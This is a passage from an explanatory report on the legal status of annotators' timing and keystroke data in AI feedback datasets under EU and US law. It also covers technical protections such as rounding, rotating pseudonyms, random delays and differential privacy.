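It also matters in law whether somebody with a shift log could still match timing data to an annotator years later. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous data. An annotator can ask a company for a copy of her personal data and complain to a regulator about its use, but she has no such rights over anonymous records. The GDPR can also bind companies outside the EU, for instance if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

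### The European test

The GDPR's opening chapter, *General provisions*, defines personal data as data relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, part of the law's preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016), whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the company or anyone else, given the cost, time and available technology.

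Timing data relate to a person more often than their collectors may assume. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company that tracks its taxis to plan routes can also see when a driver takes a break, so the data relate to the driver. Submission and response times reveal an annotator's breaks in the same way.

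The EDPB defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. In one of its examples, an advertising company recognises visitors across several websites by a code derived from their devices. The company receives no names, but the visitors still count as identified. If a platform used typing rhythm to find that two unnamed accounts belonged to one person and then blocked both, it would apparently have identified that person too, although technically it had only linked the accounts.

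The risk of identification only has to be insignificant in practice, for example because a match would take disproportionate effort or because the law forbids it. The EDPB does not accept a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, since the parties can change or ignore a contract. PRISM's terms of use, which forbid re-identification, would therefore not be enough to make that dataset anonymous. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification quicker and cheaper. Lermen and colleagues have already identified people from their posts for a few dollars each.

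### Codes and typing rhythm in the GDPR

Under Article 4(5), data are pseudonymised if nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information, which the company must keep separately and protect. Records labelled "A113" meet this definition if the people who use them cannot access the list linking codes to names. Recital 26 treats pseudonymised data as information about an identifiable person if someone could use additional information to attribute them to that person.

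Typing rhythm may also fall under the stricter rules for biometric data. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A raw list of key times probably does not qualify, because no one has processed it yet. The vector that a network such as TypeNet calculates from those times is much more likely to qualify. The definition also covers data that merely confirm an identity, and companies sell typing recognition for that purpose, so typing rhythm could still qualify even if it is too unreliable to identify anyone uniquely.

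The purpose of the processing also matters, because Article 9 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person, with listed exceptions. A vendor that uses key times only to check whether annotators paste their answers is probably outside the ban. If it uses the same log to find out who runs two accounts, it probably needs an exception.

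The most obvious exception is explicit consent, but valid consent may be hard to get from annotators. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free if a contract depends on it but could be performed without it. An annotator who must accept typing recognition to receive any work is close to that situation. A vendor's need for the check to prevent fraud is not by itself an exception under Article 9.

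### Singling out, linkability and inference

European regulators have tested anonymity against three risks since 2014. Bloomberg Law's *The EU Article 29 Working Party’s Opinion on Privacy and Anonymity* describes them as singling out (isolating one person's records), linkability (connecting records about one person within or across databases) and inference (deducing someone's attributes from other values). The EDPB's 2026 draft turns them into criteria named No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. A company can safely treat data that meet all three as anonymous. If the data fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the company has to examine them further.

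A record here means all the data known to relate to the same person. All of A113's judgments form one record, even if they fill many rows, and that record fails No Record Isolation if its combination of values is unique. Most records in PRISM would fail on survey completion time alone, because nearly every participant's time is unique.

Information is likely to meet the No Linkage criterion if nobody has recorded it elsewhere and it doesn't correlate with similar information about the same person. The EDPB gives answers to an opinion survey without demographic details as a possible example. Clock times are much less likely to meet it, since a payroll system or a housemate may have a record of the same evening.

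To test for No Inference, the EDPB suggests that a company produce the released data twice, once from the full dataset and once without a particular person's records. If an inference about that person works equally well both times, it comes from knowledge of the population and not from that person's data. For example, if a file shows that nurses take longer over questions about drug doses, anyone could conclude that a particular nurse is probably slow on them, even if she had never worked on the project, so this would not breach the criterion.

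The EDPB also considers how reliable a technique is. In another of its examples, an analyst infers employees' salaries but gets only one right and cannot tell which, so the technique identifies nobody. The search of 100,000 typists by Morales and colleagues has the same weakness. A search among 227 annotators is a harder case, because about 71 percent of its matches are correct. The standard is whether a match gives enough confidence, in the circumstances, to treat someone differently, and an employer might well act on matches that accurate.

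The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for everyone in it. A single annotator who is three standard deviations slower than average could therefore make the whole file personal data, unless the publisher handles that annotator's records separately.

These rules are still drafts. Their public consultation runs until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB's separate guidelines on pseudonymisation, from January 2025, were also still a consultation version in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's report on a stakeholder event (2026). The final versions may differ, and courts can disagree with either.

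### EDPS v SRB

The most important recent ruling on coded data came from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on 4 September 2025. The case arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It then passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, each under a random 33-digit code.

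Five people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, but the CJEU set that judgment aside. The case concerned the privacy law for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

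The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out three findings that bear on feedback data:

- A personal opinion relates to its author, because it expresses that person's thinking.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal for everyone in all cases. They may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the collector can identify them, at the time of collection. It makes no difference that the recipient cannot.

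The first finding covers preference records well, since a choice between two responses is an opinion. The CJEU relied on an earlier case in which an examiner's comments on an exam script related to the examiner as well as the candidate. Examiners follow instructions, as annotators do, so an annotator's choices could relate to her even if a client's detailed instructions make them reflect the client's standards more than her own.

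The full judgment, on the legal database Lexploria, sets conditions on the second finding. The recipient must be unable to undo the protective measures, and those measures must actually prevent it from linking the data to a person, including by cross-checking the data with other information. If the recipient might pass the data to others who could link them to a person, the data are personal for that transfer and for those others. The CJEU did not decide whether Deloitte itself could have identified anyone, and it sent the rest of the case back to the lower court.

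Deloitte also received less information than AI developers often do. The SRB gave each comment its own code, so Deloitte could not tell which comments came from the same person. The SRB also removed duplicates, so Deloitte did not know whether one person or several had made a given comment. By contrast, an AI lab that receives 184 judgments under the code A113 can build a profile from them.

### A vendor and an AI lab

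If a vendor sends an AI lab preference records under codes like A113 and keeps the list of names, the records remain personal data for the vendor. The vendor must tell annotators that the lab will receive the records, even if the lab could never identify anyone.

Whether the records are anonymous to the lab depends on what other information it can get. If its contract lets it ask who A113 is, perhaps to investigate careless work, the annotator is probably identifiable to the lab too. The same is true if the lab runs the labelling tool and the tool's logs contain email addresses. If annotators also have accounts with the lab's chatbot and both systems log key times, the lab may be able to compare their typing across the two. A lab that has none of these options and receives only choices and approximate times could reasonably argue that the records are anonymous in its hands.

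It could lose that argument by sharing the file. Under the ruling and the EDPB's draft, a lab must treat the records as personal data too if it is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who may be able to identify the annotators. Publishing the file is the extreme case, because the vendor's staff could download it and compare it with their logs.

The lab may also have duties for the collection itself. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing. The EDPB notes an earlier CJEU ruling in which a party was a joint controller even though it had no access to the data. A lab that designs the task and tells the vendor to log every keystroke might also be a joint controller, even without access to the logs.

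### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a recipient-based test to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the wording quoted in Stalla-Bourdillon's *Deja vu in data protection*, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use. It also would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

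The last part would help AI labs most. A lab that could not identify annotators could share or publish their response times without treating the times as personal data, even if a vendor could match them to names. This goes further than EDPS v SRB, in which the CJEU treated the possibility of a transfer to someone who could identify people as a reason to protect the data.

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. National governments removed it from a Council draft of 20 February, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). A compromise text of 21 May also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council was still negotiating in June, so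 the original definition and the court's reading of it continue to apply.

### California and Illinois

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), biometric information includes "keystroke patterns or rhythms" that contain identifying information, if a business uses or intends to use them to establish someone's identity. An earlier version covered behavioural characteristics that *could* be used this way. Under the current wording, a company that logs keystroke times only to measure typing speed can argue that these times are not biometric information. They may still be personal information, which includes anything that could reasonably be linked to a person or household.

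The CCPA has applied fully to workers and contractors since 2023, so it protects annotators in California as well as users. It covers only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, which excludes most university projects.

Data are deidentified under the CCPA if nobody could reasonably use them to infer information about a particular person or link them to that person. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep the data from being associated with anyone, promise publicly not to re-identify them (except to test its own methods), and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. California thus requires contracts, while the EDPB regards them only as a supplement to technical protection. A preference dataset under an open licence that allows any use would seem to fail the contract condition, however well the publisher had cleaned it.

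Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is much narrower. It covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It does not list keystrokes, and it expressly excludes writing samples. People can sue for at least $1,000 if a company collects their fingerprints without written consent, but an annotator whose typing rhythm was recorded would have no claim under this law.

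### What companies tell users

Companies describe their timing data in broad terms. Arena's privacy policy of 5 September 2025, for example, covers access and page times, as well as metadata about "how, when, where and by whom" content was collected. Arena says it de-identifies data by removing whatever makes them identifiable, and that it will not try to re-identify them. The promise not to re-identify data matches one of California's conditions, but Arena does not say whether it removes or rounds times. The EDPB's draft would not allow a company to call data "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

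OpenAI and Anthropic have said more about the content of feedback than about its timing. In 2025, OpenAI told ChatGPT users that if they rated a response, it might train on the entire conversation, even if they had opted out of training. The same year, Anthropic said it stored the whole conversation and unlinked the feedback from the user's ID before using it. Unlinking removes the most direct way to identify the user, but if the record kept the exact time of the rating, anyone with access to Anthropic's account logs could probably restore the link.

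DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was more specific. When its chatbot became popular in January 2025, its privacy policy listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the data the company collected automatically. The California law uses the same phrase, so DeepSeek's lawyers may have copied the wording from a list. The policy does not show that DeepSeek recognised anyone by their typing.

### Three files

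The table applies these tests to three invented files. The verdicts are probable readings, since no court has ruled on data like these.

| | Released file with annotator codes and response times | Internal keystroke log | Released file with one judgment per person, time rounded to the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique records | Almost all | Almost all | Depends on the prompts |
| Possible links | The original logs | Typing from signed-in accounts | The original logs |
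| EU status | Personal for the publisher | Personal, and biometric if used for identification | Anonymous if nobody keeps the logs |
| California | Deidentified only if recipients accept the conditions | Personal, and biometric if used for identification | Probably deidentified, on the same conditions |
| Illinois biometric law | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Suppose a released file identifies annotators by codes such as A113, and each response time is equally likely to be any of 100 whole-second values. The chance that another annotator's first five times match A113's is one in ten billion, so A113's record is almost certainly unique. A stranger could do little with it, because nobody else has published A113's response times and average speed reveals only a few bits of identifying information. But the vendor could find A113's name by searching its log for the same five times,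 so the publisher can't treat the file as anonymous while that log exists. Deleting the log would strengthen the case for anonymity, but a second dataset with the same annotators could still weaken it.

A company that keeps an internal log of key times next to account names clearly holds personal data. Removing the names would probably not change this, because the company could compare the typing with new samples from signed-in users. Deleting the text probably would not change it either, since Stragapede and colleagues could still match typists without the key codes. The log becomes most sensitive when the company uses it to look for people who run several accounts. The company then probably needs explicit consent or another exception in the EU, and the key times become biometric information in California.

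If 1,000 people each judge the same pair of responses once on the same day, and the file records only their choice and one of four speed bands, there are eight possible records, each shared by 125 people on average. Nobody stands out unless a combination is rare. The file resembles the opinion survey in the EDPB's example and has no code linking a person's answers.

But most preference datasets give people different prompts, so every row is unique even though the times are not. The file would fail No Record Isolation, and the company would have to check whether anybody could use the prompt to find the annotator. A stranger might be able to do this if the file includes typed reasons or prompts the user wrote. If the collector wrote the prompts and the file contains no typed reasons, the main danger is the vendor's list of who judged which prompt. As long as the vendor keeps that list, it can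 look up the name behind any row, even if the publisher has altered the times.

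## Deleting, rounding and delaying timing data

Most people who see feedback data do not have the vendor's list of who judged which prompt. Collectors can protect annotators and users from people without that list by using methods that often take only a few lines of code. The safest is not to record the times at all, and the weakest is usually to add random noise to them.

### Not recording times, or deleting them early

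A labelling tool logs keystrokes only if its developers write code for it. Leaving that code out removes the strongest timing identifier, but a server may still receive keystroke times. Many pages send each character to a server as the user types, for instance to offer search suggestions, and the server can record when each one arrives. Dehling, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *You Are as You Type*, replayed the typing of 28 people in a browser in Germany and recorded the times on servers in Germany and the United States. A program that assigned each text to one of the 28 had an error rate of 2.1 to 2.4 percent with the server times and 2.9 percent with the original times. A labelling tool that saves a draft after every character would give the server the same timing data, while one that sends the typed reason only on submission would not.

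If a collector needs times for a quality check, it can run the check, store the result and delete the times. For example, it could store Potato's flag for actions faster than 500 milliseconds without the time itself. A page can also record whether an annotator typed or pasted a reason without keeping any keystroke times.

Deletion has to cover backups, clients' copies and any field that would let someone rebuild the deleted one, such as exact submission times. Keystroke logs also preserve text that the typist erased. Edwards, Hart and Shrestha (2023) therefore had to remove identifying details from every edit, as well as from the finished files, when they published 5 million logged events from 505 programming students in *Review of CSEDM Data and Introduction of Two Public CS1 Keystroke Datasets*.

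The main drawback of deleting timing data is that nobody can investigate later. A vendor that deletes keystroke times after 30 days can compare this month's accounts with each other, but it can't reopen an older case. According to *Privacy versus Information in Keystroke Latency Data*, removing all keystroke data could also prevent other researchers from repeating a study.

### Ranks in place of response times

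A collector can replace each response time with its rank among the same annotator's judgments on texts of similar length. Suppose one annotator takes 40, 55, 61, 94 and 120 seconds on five judgments, and another takes exactly twice as long on each. Their ranks are identical, so the file no longer shows which of them is slower. In the earlier illustration, average speed provided about 3 bits of identifying information for a typical MultiPref record, and using ranks reduces this to zero.

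A long ranking can still be unique. Ten judgments have about 3.6 million possible orders, so someone with the original times could recognise the annotator from the order alone. Rankings of two judgments, the length Kaufmann and colleagues used for ResponseRank, reveal much less, but 92 such pairs under one code form a long record.

The collector needs the annotator code to group the judgments but should delete it once the ranks exist, because a trainer only needs to know that judgment 17 was faster than judgment 42. Each judgment should appear in only one pair, because someone could link overlapping pairs to reconstruct the annotator's whole record.

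Replacing times with ranks would protect typing rhythm much less than it would protect response times. The recogniser in the experiment with 28 people relies partly on how a typist's letter combinations rank from fastest to slowest. People type the same combinations in different texts, so an attacker can compare the rankings across texts. This comparison would seldom work on ranked response times, because two feedback projects rarely share prompts.

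ResponseRank uses only the order of times within a group, so replacing times with ranks doesn't affect it. The methods of Echenique and colleagues and of Sawarni and colleagues need times in seconds, but Echenique and colleagues' method never uses an annotator code. A collector could therefore publish ranks without codes to support ResponseRank, or times without codes to support Echenique and colleagues' method.

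### Rounding and capping response times

Rounding makes it harder to look up exact values in another log. Five response times in whole seconds are almost certainly unique. If the collector stores only which of four equally common speed bands each time falls in, another annotator has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all five, so about 0.2 others would match in a pool of 227 people. But this protection disappears as the record grows. Twenty judgments in four bands have about a trillion possible combinations, so the annotator is unique again unless the collector also removes her code.

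Rounding does little to hide a person's average speed. Rounding to the nearest 10 seconds changes each time by up to 5 seconds, but the changes mostly cancel out, so the average over 100 judgments would typically be off by about 0.3 seconds.

Rounding helps more with clock times. If the collector rounds them to the day, an attacker can no longer see when a shift began or whether one pseudonym took over from another within five minutes. The days worked may still identify someone, though. If annotators each worked a random third of the days in a 30-day project, the chance that two of them worked exactly the same days would be about 2 in 100 million. Real annotators share weekends and busy periods, so their patterns are more alike, but an attacker with a payroll file that lists days worked could still identify many of them. Storing only the month would prevent this, but replacing dates with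 day numbers would not, because the pattern of days stays the same.

Capping replaces every time above a limit with the limit itself. This hides extreme values but not an unusually slow person. For example, speed alone could single out the annotator three standard deviations slower than average among 227 people. If the collector capped all times at a level that only 5 percent of the pool's judgments exceed, about 44 percent of her judgments would hit the cap under the earlier assumptions, compared with 3 percent for a typical annotator, so she would still stand out. The collector would have to limit her average instead, for example by shrinking all her times by the same factor until their average is at most one and a half times the pool's.

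### Rounding key times

Dehling and colleagues also tested rounding as a defence against typing recognition. Tor Browser, which is designed to resist tracking, limits its clock's precision to 16.7 milliseconds, and Firefox has an optional setting that can make its clock much coarser. When the researchers replayed the 28 people's typing through Firefox with a 200-millisecond clock, the share of texts assigned to the wrong person rose from about 3 percent to at most 24 percent, compared with 96 percent for random guessing.

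The error that a 200-millisecond clock adds to each gap between keys averages out when the typist repeats the same pair of keys, even though most gaps are shorter than 200 milliseconds. Suppose a typist usually waits 130 milliseconds between two particular keys. A clock tick falls between the two presses 65 percent of the time, and the page then records a gap of 200 milliseconds. Otherwise it records 0. The average recorded gap is 0.65 × 200 = 130 milliseconds, the true value.

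The table shows how many repetitions an attacker would need to estimate that 130-millisecond gap to within about 10 milliseconds, ignoring the typist's own variation.

| Clock step | Typical error on one gap | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7 ms (Tor Browser) | 7 ms | 1 |
| 200 ms | 95 ms | about 90 |
| 500 ms | 219 ms | about 480 |

Tor's setting therefore offers almost no protection against typing recognition. Key times on a standard desktop computer are only precise to about 16 milliseconds anyway, according to Killourhy and Maxion's *The Effect of Clock Resolution on Keystroke Dynamics* (2008), as cited in Monaco and Tappert's *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation* (2016). PasswordsCon's *The Privacy Risk Of Behavioral Profiling* (2025) describes how the writer trained a typing profile on a demonstration site in Tor Browser, and the site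 recognised him when he returned in Chrome. This is one person's demonstration, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

Much coarser rounding may prevent identification. Leinonen, Ihantola and Hellas (*Preventing keystroke based identification in open data sets*, 2017) wanted to share logs of students writing programs without revealing who the students were. According to Dehling and colleagues, the best results came from rounding times to the nearest 500 milliseconds or sorting them into 300-millisecond buckets. Students could then no longer be identified accurately, but the data still showed how experienced a programmer each one was.

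This result depends on the recogniser and on the amount of typing. Leinonen and colleagues used a recogniser that looked only at the time between pairs of letters, and Dehling and colleagues think their own recognisers are more robust than those in earlier work. Longer logs would also help an attacker. In the programming course studied in *Identification Based on Typing Patterns Between Programming and Free Text* (Peltola, Kangas and colleagues, 2017), each student typed each of the 25 most common letter pairs roughly 90 to 220 times in two weeks. At that rate, the 480 repetitions in the table would take one to three months of coursework. An annotator who types a sentence per judgment would take much longer.

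### A new pseudonym for every batch

A collector can give each annotator a new code for every batch of work, so that no code covers a long record. This protects fairly well against identification by response time. If the average MultiPref annotator had ten codes with about 18 judgments each, average speed would provide 1.4 bits of identifying information about each code instead of 3.0. Someone trying to link two of the codes by speed would gain only about 1 bit, enough to rule out half the pool.

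New codes hardly protect people whose key times are in the file. Peltola and colleagues built a typing profile for each student from 12 weeks of coursework and looked for the same students in later work:

| Later work | Right student ranked first | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Next two weeks of coursework | 96% | 100% |
| Programming exam in a computer lab | 73% | 95% |
| Essays written in the exam | 50% | 89% |

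Each comparison included 112 or 113 students, so a random guess would be right less than 1 percent of the time. Peltola and colleagues also cite a study that linked students from one course to another with 98.6 percent accuracy. The drop in accuracy on the essays suggests that a person's typing is harder to match when the task and the computer both change, but annotators usually do the same kind of task in every batch.

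Other columns can also link an annotator's old and new codes. Clock times, for example, can show one code stopping as another starts. Changing everyone's codes overnight removes this clue, but the only Portuguese nurse in both batches is still easy to follow. Changing codes therefore has to be combined with rounded times and broader categories for country and expertise.

Rotating annotator codes causes little difficulty for trainers, because ResponseRank only needs to know which judgments in a batch came from the same person. It does make it harder to measure an annotator's reliability over several months. The collector can keep a private table linking old and new codes for this purpose, but the records then remain personal data for the collector under the GDPR.

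### Why random noise wears off

If a collector adds random noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 30 seconds to every response time, a judgment that took 94 seconds might appear as 71 or 130, which hides that single time quite well. But the noise in an average of n judgments has a standard deviation of only 30 / √n seconds, so it shrinks as n grows.

| Judgments under one code | Error on the average from the noise |
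|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 9.5 seconds |
| 100 | 3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.9 seconds |

The noise hinders an attacker even less than the table suggests, because people's times vary anyway. If an annotator's own times have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, an average of 100 judgments already has an error of 6 seconds, and the noise raises it only to 6.7. To double the error to 12 seconds, the collector would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 104 seconds, which would make individual times useless to trainers.

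Noise does not average out if it stays the same across all of a person's judgments. The collector could draw one random factor for each annotator, say 1.3, and multiply all her times by it. If the factors vary as much as the annotators' typical speeds do, her average speed gives at most half a bit of identifying information, however many judgments she makes. The factor does not change the order of her times, so ResponseRank would still work.

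However, the ratios between her times stay the same, so a vendor could find her by comparing them with the ratios in its own log. Someone who knows how long she took over one judgment could calculate the factor and recover her other times. The collector also has to use the same factor in every release, because anyone who could link her records across four releases with different factors could average them and halve the error.

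In *Privacy-Protecting Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data*, a review of 101 studies, Hanisch, Arias-Cabarcos and colleagues (2021) warn that attackers can also use the connections between data points to reconstruct what random noise was meant to hide. In feedback data, the obvious connection is between response times and submission times. If a judgment is recorded as taking 130 seconds but was submitted only 80 seconds after the annotator's previous one, it probably took less than 80. Differential privacy adds a guarantee about how much an attacker can learn, which this kind of noise lacks.

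### Delaying keystrokes at random

Annotators and users can protect themselves without relying on the collector by running software that briefly delays each key event before the page receives it. This also works against a server that does its own timing, because the software delays the event itself and doesn't just change the browser's clock. The software can't release a key event before it happens, and it must keep events in order to avoid scrambling the text.

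Monaco and Tappert tested two ways of doing this. The "delay mix" holds each event for a random time between zero and a maximum. If the previous event is still waiting, the minimum rises so that the later event can't overtake it. Here is how it might treat the word "and" from the earlier example, with a maximum of 50 milliseconds:

| Event | True time (ms) | Delay (ms) | Time the page receives (ms) |
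|---|---|---|---|
| a pressed | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| a released | 95 | 12 | 107 |
| n pressed | 130 | 45 | 175 |
| d pressed | 195 | 38 | 233 |
| n released | 210 | 40 | 250 |
| d released | 280 | 20 | 300 |

The typist held the "a" for 95 milliseconds, but the page measures 77. The typist released the "n" 15 milliseconds after pressing the "d". Because the "d" press was delayed by 38 milliseconds, the "n" release had to be delayed by at least 38 − 15 = 23 milliseconds to keep the events in order.

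After releasing an event, the "interval mix" picks a random gap between zero and an upper limit. It releases the next event when that gap has passed, or as soon as the typist produces it if that is later. The limit rises when the typist is slower than the schedule and falls when events pile up, so releases roughly keep pace with the typing.

Monaco and Tappert measured how often a recogniser picked the right person after the delay mix had changed the times:

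| Average delay | Short passphrase (110 people) | Copied text (101 people) | Free text (127 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 86% | 71% |
| 26 ms | 41% | 79% | 62% |
| About 55 ms | 27% | 67% | 51% |
| About 125 ms | 16% | 53% | 36% |
| About 400 ms | 12% | 46% | 30% |
| About 880 ms | 11% | 44% | 28% |

They report that a delay of about 25 milliseconds, which users would not notice, cuts accuracy by roughly 20 percent on average. This relative drop varies a lot. With the delay mix, it was 25 percent for passphrases but only 13 percent for free text, which is the closest to a typed reason. The average seems to include the interval mix, which cut accuracy on passphrases by 40 percent at a similar delay.

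With a delay of nearly a second, the recogniser was still right 28 percent of the time on free text, about 35 times better than guessing. The samples averaged 123 characters, more than twice the length of the nurse's reason in the earlier example. Random delays blur individual gaps between keystrokes but barely change how long the whole text takes, so a fast typist still looks fast. The interval mix cut accuracy on free text to 18 percent, but its average delay of 3.8 seconds would make typing very unpleasant.

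Monaco and Tappert acknowledge that if only one person uses such a tool, its random pattern could identify that person. A collector that alters everyone's stored key times avoids this problem. It can also make much larger changes, because they don't delay the text on anyone's screen, but deleting the key times would then usually be simpler.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Tests of these defences can be misleading if the attacker in the test doesn't adapt. Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, give the example of software that hides a face by cutting the picture into blocks and always rearranging them the same way. A recogniser trained on ordinary faces would fail completely, so the defence would look perfect, but anyone who knew the arrangement could reverse it.

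One study tested defences for pictures of 1,000 people's faces and recordings of how 57 people walk. A recogniser trained on unprotected recordings did no better than guessing against any of the walking defences. Recognisers trained on protected recordings did much better against most of them, although the heaviest noise still worked. Against lighter noise, the best training data were one quarter noisy and three quarters clear recordings. Some recognisers that did worse on clear data did better on noisy data, so testing a defence against a single recogniser is not enough.

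The same thing happened with typing in the experiments by Dehling and colleagues, who also used a dataset of 51 people typing one password. When they built profiles from precise times and tested them on times rounded to 200 milliseconds, the EERs of two matchers rose from 10 and 11 percent to 77 and 91 percent. But when the profiles also came from rounded times, the error rose by no more than about 10 percentage points. An attacker who has precise samples of somebody's typing can easily round them before building the profile. An attacker who notices that a matcher is wrong 91 percent of the time can also reverse its decisions, which would make it right 91 percent of the time.

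Monaco and Tappert avoided this mistake by training their recogniser on delayed typing, so the accuracy figures above already account for an attacker who adapts to the delays. Most of the 101 studies surveyed by Hanisch and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker.

Hanisch, Todt and colleagues also recommend testing on small groups of people who are easy to tell apart, because a large crowd makes any defence look better. This suits feedback data, since an attacker who knows someone's country and expertise may have only a few candidates left. A fair test of noisy response times in MultiPref would add the same noise to the attacker's samples, try several matching methods, and report results for the ten most distinctive annotators as well as all 227.

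### What quality control, fraud checks and training still need

Deleting timing data does little harm to quality control if the collector runs its checks first. But an annotator who loses pay because the software flagged her as too fast can't dispute the flag once the evidence is gone, so the collector should keep the times until the deadline for complaints has passed.

Fraud detection is harder to reconcile with privacy. According to the University of Helsinki's *Juho Leinonen defends his PhD thesis on Keystroke Data in Programming Courses*, typing data could verify that the same student completes every assignment in an online course. A vendor could use the same method to detect rented-out accounts. The check works only because typing identifies people, so any change that prevents identification also prevents the check. The vendor can limit the harm by comparing accounts within a short period,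 storing only the result and never sending keystroke times to clients.

The case for keeping response times for training is weak so far, since they did no better than random order in the MultiPref test. Collectors who may want to train on them later can keep ranked pairs, which preserve most of that option at little risk.

The invented nurse's record shows what a cautious collector might publish:

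| Field | Stored at submission | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Record ID | c-20418 | A new random ID |
| Annotator ID | A113 | Removed once the ranks exist |
| Country and expertise | Portugal, nursing | Southern Europe, health care |
| Typed reason | "B gives it in ml, which is how we chart it on the ward" | Removed, or rewritten by somebody else |
| Response time | 94.2 seconds | Slower than one other judgment |
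| Submitted at | 11 March 2026, 22:47:09 | March 2026 |
| Key events | Times for 54 characters | "Typed, not pasted" |

The new record ID matters if the collector has published these judgments before. Without it, anyone who kept the earlier file could join the two files and recover the annotator code and any times the earlier file contained. A new ID will not prevent this if both files contain the same prompts, because the prompts can be used to match the records.

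## Differential privacy for preferences and their timing

A collector who rounds times and removes annotator codes still can't say how much an attacker could learn from the remaining data, because that depends on what else the attacker knows. Differential privacy (DP) limits what the attacker could learn, whatever else they know. The collector adds a calculated amount of randomness to everything it releases, whether a file, a statistic or a trained model.

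### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one protected unit, such as one person's data. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-DP if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. D and D′ can swap places, so no output can be much likelier with one version of the unit than with the other. This limits how far any output can move an attacker's beliefs:

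| ε | Largest change in the odds | A 50% guess can rise to | Most bits of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 4.3 |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 11.5 |
| 20 | 485 million times | almost 100% | 29 |

Many methods use a looser version, (ε, δ)-DP, which adds a number δ, typically 1 in 100,000, to the right-hand side. This allows for rare outputs that break the limit.

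Two rules make DP practical. Under post-processing, analyzing or transforming the output can't weaken the guarantee unless the original data is used again. Under basic composition, budgets add up, so two releases about the same unit with ε = 1 each have a total ε of 2.

A value of ε means little unless the collector states what unit it protects. Label-level protection hides a single choice and treats the prompt and responses as public. For the invented nurse, it would hide whether she preferred A or B on the drug-dose question. Record-level protection hides the whole preference record, including the question. Person-level protection, usually called user-level, hides everything she contributed to the project.

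### Randomised response

The simplest way to protect a label is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. Software keeps each choice with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. At ε = 1, it keeps 73.1 percent of labels and flips 26.9 percent, so a true B is 0.731 / 0.269 = e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as a true A to be published as "B". If the software runs in the annotator's browser, even the collector never learns the true choice.

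Flipping makes preferences look weaker. At ε = 1, if 70 percent of annotators prefer A, only about 59 percent of the published labels will favor A. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these labels without correction would give an estimated difference in value between the responses of 0.37 instead of 0.85. A trainer who knows the flip rate can correct for this, since (0.592 − 0.269) / 0.462 gives back 0.70, but the correction also magnifies random error. At this ε, the trainer needs about 4.7 times as many labels for the same precision.

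### Two hundred labels from one person

Label-level guarantees offer little protection to a person who gives many labels. If an annotator submits 200 labels, each with a strict budget of ε = 0.1, basic composition gives a total of 200 × 0.1 = 20 for that person, which guarantees almost no privacy.

The collector could fix a total privacy budget for each person and divide it among that person's labels, but this would make the labels nearly useless. The table assumes that 227 annotators give 200 labels each and that the collector wants to estimate the share of all labels that favour A.

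| ε per label | Share of labels flipped | ε per person | Typical error in the estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 200 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 20 | 4.7 percentage points |
| 0.005 | 49.9% | 1 | 94 percentage points |

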